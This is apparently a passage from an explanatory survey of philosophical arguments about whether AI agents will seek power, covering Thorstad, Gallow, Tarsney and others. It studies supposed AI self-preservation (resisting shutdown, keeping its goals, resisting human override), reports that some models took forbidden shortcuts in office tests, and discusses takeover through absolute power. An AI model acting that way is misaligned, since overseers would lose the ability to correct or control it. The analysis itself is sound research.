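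The 2026 paper also discusses an argument, made without theorems, that developers will deploy misaligned agents and that misaligned agents will seek catastrophic amounts of power. Thorstad replies that an agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned too. The argument needs agents that care far too little about disempowering humanity, or whose other goals easily outweigh that concern.

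Thorstad finds that many known examples of learned goals going wrong come from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests. Language models understand instructions better. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it rejected the suggestion to give everyone tumours to speed up research. This is weak evidence, since a model can act differently from how it says it would. In the office tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, some models took forbidden shortcuts.

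Thorstad thinks theorists turned to theorems because informal arguments of this kind failed to persuade people. If the theorems also fall short, policymakers and philanthropists may be giving existential risk from AI more attention than the arguments justify, and poverty or climate change may deserve relatively more. The objections to the 2021 theorems cannot support this conclusion alone, because it also requires the informal arguments to fail.

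### Gallow's random desires

Gallow grants Bostrom a good deal: a superintelligent agent, nicknamed Sia, will have desires, and unless somebody plans them carefully, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. In the model, a "world" is a way things might turn out, and each world has a number for how well it satisfies Sia. The draw has three properties:

- Every world's number has the same expected value.
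- Each number is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it.
- Learning the numbers for some worlds tells us nothing about the others.

Under these assumptions, when Sia makes a one-off choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one, however different they are. This is because replacing every number with its mirror image on the other side of the expected value reverses Sia's preference, and the mirrored desires are just as likely as the originals.

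Biases can appear when there are three or more acts. Gallow now assumes that the numbers follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every world, and that each world includes a record of what Sia chose. The spread of an act's expected utility is then proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds the act might lead to. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two worlds. An act with a wider spread is more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst. So Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, although in Gallow's illustration with three acts the bias is modest, with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Even without the normal distribution, the probability of any one act is at least 25% when there are three acts and 12.5% when there are four.

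The result closest to the power-seeking theorems comes from a sequence of choices. Each day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With ten prizes whose values have the same distribution, Sia has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day, because the first prize has only a 10% chance of being the best. Sia is therefore biased towards options that leave more choices for later.

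By similar reasoning, Sia is often biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two outcomes, or change them and get a third for certain. If the values of the three outcomes come from the same continuous distribution, keeping its desires is best with probability 2/3.

Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, resources or cognitive enhancement, and uses Russian roulette to show why more choices needn't mean more safety. In each round, Sia can either end the game safely or play, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If the game has at most ten rounds, there are 11 plans, and ten of them begin by playing. If Sia were equally likely to adopt any plan, it would usually risk its life.

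The 2021 theorems don't have this odd consequence. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply because the risky branch, as in Givoli's Pac-Man game with random ghosts, contains no copy of the safe one.

In an online comment on the draft, Gallow applied two of the biases to plans for seeking power. Such plans may be favoured because there are more of them, but they may be less predictable, which counts against them. Gallow had no idea which effect would be stronger. Even if eliminating humanity were more likely than some alternative, it might still be very unlikely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably pick neither.

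### Comparing random desires with the orbit count

The random draw and the orbit count can give different results. In the table, the ordinary fork has shutdown on the left and a choice between B and C on the right. In the other version, a coin toss determines whether the right side leads to B or C.

| Method | Ordinary fork | Coin-toss fork |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit count | At least as many reward functions favour right as left | Depends on the orbit |
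| Gallow's random draw | Right, with probability 2/3 if every world has the same distribution | Each side has probability 1/2 |

In the coin-toss fork, left has the majority if two end states are worth 1 and the other is worth 0, as in the earlier example, but right has the majority if only one end state is worth 1. These are different orbits, so a theorem that must hold in every orbit can't favour either side. Swapping high values for low ones turns each case into the other, so the assumption of symmetry balances them and Gallow gets exactly 50%.

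Gallow's weakest assumption is that the values Sia places on different outcomes are independent. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably also like a world with a million and one. If Sia always values B and C equally, the second option on the right adds nothing, and the probability of going right in the ordinary fork falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

The orbit count can start from a belief like that, but rearranging the states also produces beliefs that match shutdown with B or shutdown with C. Going right is better under both of those and equally good under the original. The count therefore still favours going right, because it includes two beliefs that perhaps nobody holds. When critics objected online to how the model distributes probabilities, Gallow asked which distribution they would use instead and said this one was an attempt to be charitable to Bostrom's thesis.

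### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to defend part of the thesis. Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems are too specialised, because they assume particular kinds of environment and an agent that adds up rewards over time. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to a final outcome, and lets the agent rank the outcomes in any way.

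Tarsney assumes the agent's utilities are random in a weaker sense than Gallow does. Every rearrangement of them is equally likely, no range of utilities is impossible, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes, but the utilities need not be independent. In the ordinary fork, such an agent goes right with probability 2/3.

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger one. If that position expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as an all-purpose resource might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

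Gallow warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful, just as birthday candles would be useful if they were free. Tarsney replies that the results also show that agents would take risks to gain power. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would accept a small enough risk of a worse outcome for a chance at a position that is better whatever its goals. Survival often fits the definition too, because a living agent can usually get whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing.

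But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what every such random agent will tend to choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. The other option lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

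| Utilities of the outcomes | Rule one out | Raise one |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The kind of power an agent wants depends on how easy it is to please. An agent that finds only one outcome bad wants the power to prevent it, while an agent that finds only one outcome good wants the power to bring it about. We therefore can't say which option gives an agent more of the power it wants without knowing more about the agent.

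Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind prefers any other position to absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The thesis is therefore most informative if one AI could gain overwhelming control, and much less informative if AIs have many rivals and seeking power is risky.

Even then, one agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. If friends ordering pizza will all accept whatever anyone suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney expects conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but leaves it to others to work out when that happens.

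### Replies from people worried about AI risk

Bales's work supports both sides of the debate. As Thorstad quotes them, Bales and two colleagues define instrumental convergence as the claim that certain subgoals, including resisting shutdown, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Gallow finds much of that claim plausible, and Thorstad's objections don't refute it. The claim doesn't predict behaviour without a further argument, and Ngo and Bales look for one in how developers train AI systems. Thorstad also cites Bales's doubts about whether AI agents will maximise expected utility. Bales doesn't seem to have replied directly to Thorstad.

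Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, concede that AIs might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. A state, for example, can seek power without destroying rival states, partly because it may care a little about the people who live in them. They cite Gallow and regard the exact force of convergence arguments as unsettled.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes a bias that Gallow accepts, toward preserving one's goals. It argues that rational agents needn't have this bias, because changing a goal isn't in itself a failure to take the means to it. The 2021 theorems don't depend on whether this argument is right, since they hold each agent's reward function fixed.

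*The Veto Variable* tries to avoid choosing a distribution. It derives the direction of an AI's incentive concerning human override from assumptions about persistence, and cites the convergence literature only as supporting evidence. Gallow's objection to random goals therefore doesn't apply, though the assumptions about persistence need their own defence. The paper concedes that the size of the incentive is an open question, so we can't tell whether an AI would act on it when doing so had drawbacks.
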